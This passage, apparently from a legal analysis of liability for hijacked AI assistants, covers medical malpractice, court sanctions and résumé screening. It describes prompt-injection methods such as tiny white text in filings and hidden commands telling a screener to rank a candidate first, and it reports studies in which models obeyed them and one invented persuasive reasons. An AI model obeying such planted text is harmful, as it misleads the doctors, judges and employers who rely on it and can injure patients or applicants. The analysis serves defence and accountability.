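If the doctor was negligent, the hospital may be vicariously liable, even if the doctor was an independent contractor whom it presented as its own staff. In these contractor cases, patients increasingly don't have to prove that they would have gone elsewhere had they known the doctor wasn't hospital staff.

The hospital's own conduct matters more when the doctor did nothing wrong, as may be true of the false kidney summary. American hospitals already have a duty to check a doctor's competence before letting them practise there, and to repeat the check, typically every two years. A patient's lawyer could argue that a hospital should likewise review an AI assistant's record of errors and any independent certification, test how it works with the hospital's staff, and check it again when the vendor updates the model. Courts might find the comparison with hiring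 a doctor far-fetched. They are even less likely to require a hospital to supervise every recommendation as the assistant makes it.

*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about defective jaw implants, is one of the few decisions about a hospital's duty to evaluate the products it uses. The appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for an implant that the treating doctor had chosen. It left open whether the hospital had been negligent in not investigating the implant. The judges worried that such a duty could raise the cost of care while adding little safety, especially if hospitals repeated the federal regulator's work.

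That worry is less convincing for prompt injection because, although a regulator or vendor can test the model, the hospital decides which outside letters the assistant reads and whether the optional protections are on. The patient's case would be strongest if the hospital had switched off one of the vendor's protections or ignored a warning about this kind of attack. It would be weaker if the hospital had done what most others do, because courts usually compare a hospital with its peers. If few hospitals screen letters for hidden text, failing to do so isn't obviously negligent, though official warnings make that defense less persuasive over time.

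The outcome of a malpractice case could depend on the hospital's records. Berz describes *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet*, in which an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. The court treated the worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had caused the gap in the evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v. Neelakandan*, by contrast, the court did not treat a missing call log this way, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that hospitals using AI should record what the system recommended and how the doctor responded, and points to the EU AI Act's requirement that deployers of high-risk systems keep automatic logs for at least six months.

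If the assistant was hijacked, the hospital would also need the letter's original electronic file, because a printout may not contain the hidden text. Without the file, the hospital might be unable to prove that there was an attacker.

One physician in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* worried that documenting whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice could affect their liability. Another thought that following the institution's guidelines "protects you from liability". If a hospital tells its doctors to use the assistant's summaries, that instruction helps the doctor's defence and gives the patient a better argument against the hospital.

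### Experiments with mock jurors

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment based on the imaginary chemotherapy case. In March 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults online and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension and other checks. Each participant read one version of the case. The AI, which had all the relevant regulatory approvals, recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

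In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning that participants found the decision more reasonable.

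| Participants | Accepts standard dose | Accepts nonstandard dose | Rejects nonstandard dose | Rejects standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

In 2020, American participants found it slightly more reasonable to accept the nonstandard dose than to reject it, although Price and colleagues had reasoned that a doctor takes a legal risk by following nonstandard advice and is safe in rejecting it. In the later experiment, Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the three groups. Their statistical test supported treating the two decisions as equivalent, but it allowed a gap of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the Americans, so a modest difference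 could still exist.

For the PATIENT example, the most useful comparison is between two doctors who both gave the high dose, one on the AI's advice and the other against it. In 2020, the AI's recommendation raised the rating from 3.87 to 5.09. By 2023, the difference among Americans had shrunk from 1.22 points to 0.42, though still statistically significant. It was 0.76 points among German doctors and close to zero among German adults. So an AI recommendation may help a doctor who gave an excessive dose, but how much depends on who is judging, and Americans seem to give it less weight than they did in 2020.

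These results are ratings of reasonableness, not verdicts. The participants heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Nearly half of the Americans recruited for the later study either didn't finish or failed its attention checks. The German doctors came from four academic hospitals and may differ from the experts a court would appoint.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Brown and their colleagues asked more than 1,300 mock jurors to judge radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants also learned how often its all-clear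 results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

The same team then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises the experiment, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, they read it first without the AI and then again with its result.

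According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after a single read. After two reads, 74 of 140 (53%) did, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion on both reads. The difference is large, at 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. AJMC's text reverses the result at one point, but its headline and counts agree with Penn State's account.

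### Would jurors treat hijacked advice the same way?

None of these medical experiments used a hijacked AI. The radiology results are especially easy to misapply because the largest effects concern a doctor who rejected correct advice, while a doctor deceived by a hijacked assistant has followed wrong advice. The closest radiology result is for cases where the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. There, the AI's mistake lowered the share siding with the patient by only about six points compared with no AI.

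The chemotherapy experiments are closer to the PATIENT example, since the doctors who accepted the AI's advice were following a recommendation that harmed the patient. Some participants judged a case involving a 4,500 mg dose, five times the standard one and more extreme than the tripled opioid dose. But they had no way to tell whether that dose was absurd or merely unusual, and the AI was supposed to be tailoring it to the patient. In a real opioid case, the patient's expert would tell the jury that the dose had no medical justification. The participants' relatively lenient ratings therefore probably overstate how well the doctor in the PATIENT example would do.

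The experiments may be a better guide to the case of the false kidney summary, where the doctor's treatment looks standard. Three of the four groups gave accepting standard advice their highest rating, and the fourth, German doctors, gave it almost their highest. But participants weren't asked whether the doctor should have checked the facts behind the advice, which would be the main issue in court.

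It's hard to predict how jurors would react to news of an attack. They might see the doctor as another victim. The Brown experiment gives this some support, because jurors were more forgiving once they knew that the AI could be wrong. Or they might decide that a doctor who knew such systems could be hijacked should have been more careful. Strictly, the jury should judge the doctor by what a competent colleague would have known at the time, so discovering the attacker later shouldn't affect whether the decision was reasonable, but jurors may find that discovery hard to set aside. A direct test would show jurors the same recommendation and injury, and change only whether the error was accidental or planted.

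Jurors may also move blame from a party that can't pay to one that can. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault in cases about generative AI, including a harmful weight-loss plan and data loss. At first, participants could assign fault to the AI, and 36% did. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked for a new division. Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting.

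In the PATIENT example, the doctor is the user. The result is only suggestive, because none of the cases involved malpractice, but it gives doctors a reason not to count on a jury blaming the AI. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a Romanian survey experiment, cites surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for harm involving AI, while doctors more often named developers and institutions.

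The experiments also bear on what doctors do before anyone is injured. A doctor who rejects a planted dose prevents the overdose and never has to defend the decision. But doctors don't know in advance which recommendations are planted, and they know that a jury may be harsh on someone who overruled an AI that was right. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that this risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. The same pressure would make doctors more likely to follow a hijacked recommendation.

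Reading twice may reduce that pressure. A doctor could write down a dose before seeing the assistant's suggestion. A tripled dose would then stand out, and the note would be evidence of independent judgment. The AI in the *Nature Health* experiment was right, so the experiment doesn't show that jurors would reward this precaution when the AI is wrong. Reading twice also wouldn't help with the false kidney summary unless the doctor took the test results from the lab record, because otherwise both decisions would rest on the same false information.

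## Does the attacker's act excuse everyone else?

A hospital or vendor sued over the overdose in the PATIENT example could argue that a criminal caused it. American courts usually decide whether to accept this defence by asking whether the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. They don't appear to have applied this test to a hijacked assistant yet. The closest lawsuit is probably one about a baby who died after a cyberattack cut off a hospital's fetal monitors, and the hospital settled it before trial.

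### The Springhill lawsuit

In July 2019 criminals attacked Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, with ransomware. The hospital shut down its network for nearly eight days. Staff couldn't open patient records or use the equipment that monitors fetal heartbeats, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cyberattack on Alabama hospital linked to 1st alleged ransomware death*.

Teiranni Kidd entered the hospital on 16 July and gave birth the next day. Her daughter, Nicko Silar, was born with the umbilical cord around her neck and had severe brain damage. In January 2020 Kidd sued the hospital and Katelyn Parnell, the doctor who delivered Nicko. Nicko died that April, and Kidd's *First Amended Complaint* (2020) added wrongful death claims.

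The Independent's *Hospital ransomware attack caused baby’s death by shutting down heart rate display* reported that Kidd accused the hospital of doing too little to prevent the attack and of hiding how serious it was. She said she would have gone elsewhere if she had known. HIPAA Journal reported that she also alleged that doctors and nurses, distracted by the outage, had missed tests that would have revealed the cord. She argued that the staff would have performed an emergency caesarean if they had had the monitor readings.

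The hospital denied wrongdoing. According to the Associated Press (2021), it argued that any blame lay with Parnell, who knew the systems were down and still judged the delivery safe. It also argued that Alabama law did not require it to give Kidd details of the attack. Parnell and her medical group denied that she had caused the injuries. Parnell had written "This was preventable" in a text message, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The message could have supported both Kidd's case against the hospital and the hospital's argument that Parnell was to blame.

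The hospital settled with Kidd on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial was due to start, so no jury heard these arguments (McGee, 2024, *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement*). A month later, Kidd's lawyers told the court that the hospital was refusing to pay unless she accepted new terms. The amount is hidden in the public court papers, and McGee mentions no separate settlement with Parnell. Without a trial, the case set no precedent on who is responsible when a cyberattack leaves clinicians without information they need.

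In these reports, the hospital blamed the doctor and not the hackers, perhaps because of the order of events. A superseding cause has to come after the defendant's own careless act, but most of Kidd's complaints were about what the hospital and Parnell did once the attack was under way. The hackers' crime could have been a superseding cause only for the claim that the hospital had failed to keep them out.

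The same point separates the defendants in the PATIENT example. The vendor designed the assistant and the hospital chose its settings before the attacker planted the text, so both can at least argue that the crime ended their responsibility. The doctor signed the prescription afterwards, so the attack matters to the doctor's case mainly because it could explain why a competent colleague might have been deceived too.

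The Springhill analogy is also weaker because the staff there knew that the monitors were unavailable and could have changed their plans, while a hijacked assistant gives a doctor false information that looks normal. A hospital could hardly argue that its doctor was "fully aware" of a problem nobody had noticed. The analogy would be much closer if the hospital discovered the hijack and let doctors keep using the assistant without telling them.

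Causation would also be easier to prove in the PATIENT example. Rachel Rose, a lawyer not involved in the Springhill case, told McGee that similar deaths may not have led to lawsuits because causation is so hard to prove. In 2020, early reports attributed a patient's death to a ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital, but investigators later found that the disruption was not directly related to the death.

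### When a crime ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability

Courts once readily excused careless defendants if a criminal acted afterward. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline leaked from a railway's derailed tank car, and a man struck a match that set off an explosion. The Kentucky court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had lit the gasoline on purpose.

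Later courts have been less generous. Many draw on the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. A Restatement binds a court only if the court adopts it. Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a third party's deliberate wrong or crime is a superseding cause, which relieves the defendant of liability, even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it. The exception is when the defendant should have realised that somebody was likely to take that opportunity.

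Section 449 strengthens the exception. If the likelihood of a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, the crime doesn't excuse the defendant. For example, if a security company's guard falls asleep and a burglar breaks in, the burglary doesn't excuse the company.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* reaches a similar result through different reasoning. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else to do wrong. Section 34 limits the defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

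In the PATIENT example, suppose the hospital had switched off the software that scans incoming letters for hidden instructions. Switching it off would have been careless because a stranger's text might then change the assistant's advice, which is what happened. The attack would not excuse the hospital under either Restatement if the scanner would have caught the text.

Suppose instead that the hospital's only mistake was to start using the assistant before finishing a privacy review. If it had waited, the assistant would not have read the letter and the patient would have been safe. But starting early was careless because confidential data might leak. A planted dose is a different risk, so the hospital would have a good defence.

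In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a Pennsylvania hospital operator tried to avoid responsibility for crimes committed by hackers, who had stolen personal data about some 62,000 of its employees and used it to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had stored the data on computers without adequate security. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that UPMC had a duty to take reasonable care of the data and that the hackers' crimes did not remove that duty. The court was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, not whether UPMC had been careless, and the employees had lost money rather than suffered physical injury. Still, a hospital that lets an assistant read letters from outside creates an opening for strangers, much as UPMC allegedly did.

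The vendor and hospital might also argue that the doctor's signature was a superseding cause. This is hard to argue because, under section 447 of the second Restatement, a later person's foreseeable carelessness generally doesn't excuse the earlier wrongdoer. A company that sells an assistant to save doctors time can reasonably expect that some of them will sign too quickly. The argument might be stronger if the doctor had noticed that the dose was dangerous and prescribed it anyway.

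### Does publicity make a hijack foreseeable?

Other evidence besides official warnings shows that prompt injection is well known. OWASP, an international organisation for software security, ranks it as the top risk for applications built on language models. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, an August 2026 ruling about hidden text in a court filing, a Connecticut judge wrote that the tactic "is now everywhere". The judge added that any incoming document could carry it, in a passage quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026). As a trial court ruling, it wouldn't bind a judge in a malpractice case, but a patient's lawyer could cite it.

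Whether general publicity about these attacks is enough to make one foreseeable depends partly on the state. When customers sue a business over an assault on its premises, some courts look for similar crimes at or near the same place, while others consider all the circumstances. A hospital could cite the stricter approach and argue that nobody had ever planted text in one of its referral letters. That approach probably fits poorly here, because hidden text exploits a known weakness in a product that the vendor chose to sell and the hospital chose to install, whereas a shop can be robbed even if nothing is wrong with its building.

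A court should also judge defendants by what they could have known when they acted. A hospital that connected an assistant to its incoming letters in late 2026 had far more warning than one that did so in early 2023. The court can also expect the vendor to know more than the hospital, and the hospital more than the doctor. The doctor may never have heard of prompt injection but knows that a recommended dose can be wrong.

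Even a foreseeable attack doesn't make a defendant liable unless the defendant was careless. If the vendor used one of the most resistant models and added sensible protections, reasonable care might not have been enough to prevent the attack. The vendor would then defeat a negligence claim without having to argue that the attack was a superseding cause.

The patient's best reply might be that the hospital should not have let the assistant recommend opioid doses at all. David C's advice about systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk would support this. The hospital could respond that the doctor's review made the risk tolerable. The court would then have to examine how much protection that review gave.

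### Who pays the attacker's share?

If several parties are liable, the jury in most American states assigns each a percentage of the fault. Suppose the patient in the PATIENT example loses $2 million, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the vendor, 10% to the hospital and 10% to the doctor. The attacker's share is $1.2 million, but nobody can find the attacker.

Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The patient collects $400,000 from the vendor and $200,000 each from the hospital and the doctor, for a total of $800,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $2 million from any one of the three, and whoever pays can try to recover part of it from the others.

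Some states have rules that fall between these two. Under section 14 of the third Restatement's volume on apportionment, a defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong must cover the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The Tennessee Supreme Court took another approach in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), in which a nurse attacked by a psychiatric patient sued the psychiatrist. It held that a jury should not compare a careless defendant's fault with that of a deliberate attacker if the attack was the foreseeable risk the defendant had created.

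The table applies these rules to the $2 million loss, assuming that all three defendants can pay and that they divide the attacker's share in proportion to their own fault where they have to cover it together.

| Rule | Vendor pays | Hospital pays | Doctor pays | Patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only liability | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Section 14, applied to the hospital alone | $400,000 | $1.4 million | $200,000 | $2 million |
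| Attacker left out of the comparison | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Joint and several liability | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |

Section 14 would suit a hospital that had ignored a warning about prompt injection, because it failed to guard against that specific danger. It is less likely to cover the doctor, whose mistake was not checking a dose. The rule addresses an odd effect of several-only liability, under which the party responsible for preventing a crime owes less the more wicked the criminal was. The European Union's new product liability rules avoid this effect for makers of defective products, whose liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party contributed to the harm.

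In some states, the rule depends on the kind of loss. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If the patient's $2 million loss were split equally between the two, the patient could collect $1 million for the economic loss and $400,000 for pain and suffering.

Joint and several liability protects the patient when a defendant goes bankrupt as well as when the attacker disappears. If the vendor in the example had no money, the patient could still collect $2 million from the hospital and the doctor, instead of the $400,000 available under the several-only rule. The hospital and doctor would understandably object to paying for a loss that was 80% the fault of others.

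The choice of rule also affects how much the defendants gain by proving that an attack took place. Under several-only liability, the jury will divide the whole $2 million among the three of them unless they can show that somebody planted the text. Showing this saves them $1.2 million, which makes the letter's original electronic file very valuable to them.

The 60% in the example is invented, and real juries are unpredictable. Under section 8 of the apportionment volume, a jury should consider each party's awareness of the risk, any intent to harm and how strongly its conduct contributed to the injury. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California case about an attack in a bar's car park, the jury gave the attacker 75% of the fault, the bar 20% and the victim 5%. But after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a New York jury gave the building's owner, the Port Authority, 68% and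 the terrorists 32%. The Port Authority had been warned years earlier that someone could bomb the underground garage. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had immunity as a public body, which a private vendor wouldn't have.

Jurors might take a similar view of a vendor or hospital that ignored warnings about prompt injection. If they assigned the attacker only 32% of the fault, the patient could collect $1.36 million even under several-only liability.

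### Courts that punished hidden prompts

Judges have readily punished people who plant hidden prompts in court documents. In the Brazilian labour case of May 2026, the two lawyers represented a worker suing an employer. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* reports that they hid text instructing any AI system to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge its documents. That wording seems aimed at an assistant used by the employer's lawyer, although the court also considered the danger to its own systems.

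The employer never filed a defence, but the judge held that the wrong was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the petition. The fine was 10% of the amount claimed, half the legal maximum, and each lawyer could have to pay all of it. The judge punished the lawyers rather than their client because only the lawyers controlled what the petition contained. According to Sagin, the court found the text while examining the file, but a court announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) credits the court's AI tool, Galileu.

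Other Brazilian courts have followed. An appeals court in Bahia, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, fined a party over a hidden command to grant every request and referred the matter for disciplinary and criminal investigation. The country's Supreme Court dealt with its first such case in September (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). The lawyer admitted hiding the text and blamed "anguish". The fine was R$5,000, or about $1,000 (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*).

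In the Connecticut case, Matthew Elliott was suing a medical company without a lawyer. Elliott's filings contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model to agree with them and reverse a clerk's earlier decision. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the documents on paper (Bush and Gray, 2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*). Elliott claimed to be auditing the court's use of AI. The judge didn't believe this, especially because Elliott had kept hiding messages after a warning.

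The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text could not have influenced a ruling. Spader still found that "the wrong lies in the attempt" and compared the hidden text to a secret conversation with a judge, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. Elliott must now file on paper instead of electronically, but the lawsuit can continue. When 404 Media tested one of the documents on ChatGPT for *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the model rejected Elliott's motion and, when asked, replied that it had noticed and ignored the hidden text.

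These rulings would not help the patient in the PATIENT example recover money. The Brazilian labour court's fine goes to the federal government, and Elliott's punishment involved no payment. The judges relied on duties of honesty that lawyers and parties owe to a court. Someone who tampers with a referral letter doesn't owe those duties to a hospital, but could face criminal charges and a claim for fraud or battery. A job applicant who hides text in a résumé mostly risks losing the job.

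The Brazilian case could easily have harmed the employer. If its lawyer had asked an assistant to draft the defence and filed the weak draft it produced, the employer might have lost a case it could have won. Brazilian courts can order people who litigate in bad faith to compensate the other side, so the employer could have pursued whoever planted the text. It might also have sued its own lawyer for malpractice, and the lawyer's position would have been much like that of the doctor who signed the prescription. Spader wrote that lawyers must "know and … review what they feed into these systems", which would support the employer's claim against the lawyer. Sagin recommends copying the text of an opponent's document into a plain text editor, which reveals hidden words, and estimates that this takes five seconds. A lawyer who skipped that check would have trouble blaming everything on the attacker.

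## Hidden text in résumés and the employer who relies on the ranking

Researchers found hidden text in about 2,000 résumés in one recruiting software company's files, while courts have caught only a handful of hidden prompts in legal filings. In the APPLICANT example, an AI ranks a résumé with hidden text first, and the hiring manager rejects a better-qualified applicant who is 55. The rejected applicant would probably have no claim against the employer, because American law forbids discrimination but mostly allows poor hiring decisions.

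### What the hireEZ résumés contained

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,682 real résumés with names and contact details removed. The résumés came from hireEZ, which took part in the research and has built the resulting detectors into its products. Of these, 83,277 came from the company's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

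The main detector first searched each PDF for text that a person could hardly see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the background. A language model then judged whether each suspicious passage was an attempt to manipulate the screening. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second.

Based on manual checks, the researchers estimated that 86% of the detector's flags were correct. If that holds for both sets, about 280 résumés were flagged wrongly. Typical false alarms were decorative text and fragments left by document converters. The researchers still call their 1% a conservative lower bound, because the detector may have missed some hidden text. They found none in 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared, but even if 1% of the cleared résumés had contained hidden text, a sample of that size would have shown none more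 than a third of the time. The true share could therefore be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, applicants had hidden lists of skills, credentials, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no commands. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions to the software, which is prompt injection in the strict sense. Hiding lists is an older trick that worked on simple keyword searches, and Zhang and colleagues found examples from 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés.

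An employer needs a different protection against each of the two tricks. In a test on 10,000 of the résumés, PromptGuard and PromptArmor, two general-purpose detectors that look for suspicious commands, caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise protection against prompt injection even if its product missed most hidden text.

Reports of the trend seem to conflict. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's summary of the research, reports that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But Zhang and colleagues found that the share of manipulated résumés in the matching product fell over those months, from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. In the tracking systems, the share was 0.6–0.8% from 2019 to 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in late 2025.

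Both can be right if hireEZ was handling many more résumés. The sevenfold figure does not appear in the paper, but probably refers to the estimated number of manipulated résumés per month, which the researchers calculated by multiplying each month's share by the total volume. For that number to rise sevenfold while the share fell by a third, the volume must have grown about tenfold. So hireEZ received more résumés with hidden text, even though a typical applicant was less likely to use it in late 2025 than in 2024.

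The researchers did not test whether hidden text got anyone an interview or a job. Their data contained no hiring decisions, and they did not want to interfere with real applications.

### What an injection does to a ranking

Experiments with invented résumés suggest that a single sentence can be enough to raise a candidate's ranking. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two older models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, rank ten candidates for an IT support job. When all ten were equally experienced, a command to rate one candidate above the rest moved that candidate up by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini.

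The researchers then mixed five candidates who had ten years' experience with five who had only five. A command in one of the weaker résumés raised it by 6.5 places with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. If DeepSeek otherwise ranked the five stronger candidates first, the average weaker candidate would move from eighth place to first or second. The advantage shrank as more candidates used commands, and with DeepSeek it almost disappeared when eight of the ten did. At the rates in the hireEZ data, most candidates who used a command would be competing with few others who had done the same.

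When one résumé jumps from eighth place to first, the seven candidates it overtakes each drop one place. Most of them would not have got the job anyway. The rejected applicant in the APPLICANT example was harmed only if they would otherwise have come first, or if the drop pushed them off the shortlist. Either could be hard to prove, because rankings also change for trivial reasons. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four models to choose between pairs of résumés, and all four picked the stronger candidate significantly more often when that candidate's résumé was shown second.

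A hijacked assistant can also give the manager persuasive reasons for a bad choice. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) had two versions of Qwen 3 30B compare three invented candidates for a data science job. The best candidate had a PhD in computational linguistics. The worst had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier, but his CV contained a hidden command to select him.

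Both versions recommended the cashier. The standard version claimed that he had worked with Python, which a manager could disprove by reading his CV. The reasoning version, which works through a problem before answering, invented no skills but argued that, as a native German speaker, he was the only candidate who would integrate seamlessly. This argument is harder to catch because every statement about the cashier could be true. The experiment shows that this can happen, but Wirth tested only one model family and did not measure how often it does.

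Roy and colleagues examined the model's stated reasons more systematically. In all 93 comparisons where a manipulation reversed the model's decision, the stated justification also had a new fault. A manager therefore has a much better chance of noticing that something is wrong by comparing the justification with the visible résumé than by reading the justification alone.

Simple defences help some models more than others. Roy and colleagues report that models followed commands in résumés about 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% of the time when the software warned the model about the résumé and marked its text as untrusted. The warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the commands even when the text was marked, so an employer would have to test the model it uses.

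In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) reports an even better result for a similar defence. All 72 injected documents in a set of 104 fooled the undefended system, and none fooled the defended one. However, the screener in this benchmark was a simple program that Barach wrote to obey commands outside a marked area and ignore those inside it, so the perfect score follows from the design. Barach acknowledges this and warns against treating the score as a prediction for real systems. The result for filters alone is more informative. Filters that removed invisible text and known command phrases still let 12 of the 72 attacks through, because the attacker could reword a command and leave it visible.

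### Why an unfair rejection can be lawful

A private employer in the United States can generally reject the best candidate for a poor reason or no reason, unless a contract or a specific law forbids it. Relying on a manipulated ranking is careless, but that alone doesn't violate discrimination law.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, brought its first AI hiring lawsuit against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company. It accused the company of using software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the company settled in 2023. An applicant whom that software rejected lost the job because of age, whereas the applicant in the APPLICANT example lost it because somebody else cheated.

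The applicant could still try to prove intentional discrimination. Under the framework from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a qualified applicant over 40 who lost the job to someone substantially younger can require the employer to give a lawful reason for the rejection. The employer would answer that it followed the ranking. The applicant must then persuade the jury that this reason was a pretext and that age was the real cause.

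Evidence of the hijack would help the employer here. Courts usually ask whether an employer honestly believed its reason, even if it was mistaken. The hidden text explains why a worse candidate came first, and it has nothing to do with age. The employer's position would be much weaker if the manager had found the text before making the offer and still followed the ranking. A jury might then doubt that the ranking was the real reason, and under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) it may infer discrimination from a false explanation.

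Creel and Rynarzewska expect juries to be hostile to employers in such cases. In *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, they cite a Pew survey in which more than eight in ten American adults were concerned about bias in AI hiring decisions. That concern could hurt an employer who claims not to have known that its tool was biased. It should matter less when the employer can produce a résumé containing a hidden command.

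Employers can't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Creel and Rynarzewska describe a May 2026 ruling on cancelled federal grants, in which a New York judge rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, rather than the government, was responsible for discriminating against certain viewpoints. That was a constitutional case, but the same argument would probably also fail for an employer who adopts an AI's recommendation.

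A hijacked assistant might give a discriminatory reason for its ranking. Suppose an American manager copied the argument about native speakers from Wirth's experiment into the hiring file. A rejected immigrant who spoke the language fluently could cite it as evidence of national-origin discrimination, even if the manager had no discriminatory motive.

### How cheating could produce a disparate impact

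To prove disparate impact, the applicant must identify a specific practice and show that it puts a protected group at a statistical disadvantage. In a race or sex case, the employer can respond that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good, less discriminatory alternative. In an age case, the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

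Here the practice would be ranking résumés by text that people can't see. On its face it treats everyone alike, but it could hurt older applicants if younger ones hid text more often. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, half from people aged 40 or over, and the two groups are equally good. Hidden text appears in 1.5% of the younger applicants' résumés and 0.5% of the older applicants', and it always secures an interview. The employer divides the remaining interviews evenly among everyone else.

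| Interviews available | Under 40 | 40 or over | Older group's rate as a share of the younger group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 105 | 95 | 91% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests disparate impact. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups, but lawyers also use it as a rough guide in age cases. With 200 interviews, the cheating changes the rates too little to cross that line. With 50, the same 20 cheats take 40% of the interviews, and the older group's rate falls to 67% of the younger group's.

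Even then, the employer could argue that a gap of 30 to 20 might be due to chance. Courts often look for a difference of about two standard deviations, and this one is about 1.4. Three similar rounds of hiring with the same result would together give about 2.5, so an applicant would need data on many decisions.

Nobody has shown that groups differ this much. Zhang and colleagues had no data on race, sex or age, but they did record experience, which roughly indicates age. In the matching product, 1.4% of applicants with 15 to 20 years' experience had hidden text, compared with about 0.8% of those with more than 20. Rates varied less in the tracking systems. Applicants in Asia and Europe also had somewhat higher rates than those in North America, but location is a weak indicator of national origin.

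The 55-year-old applicant in the example may also be unable to sue over disparate impact, depending partly on where they live. Two federal appeals courts held in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019) that the disparate impact provision of federal age discrimination law protects employees but not outside applicants. But in March 2026, the judge in the Workday lawsuit let age claims proceed despite the argument that the law doesn't cover applicants.

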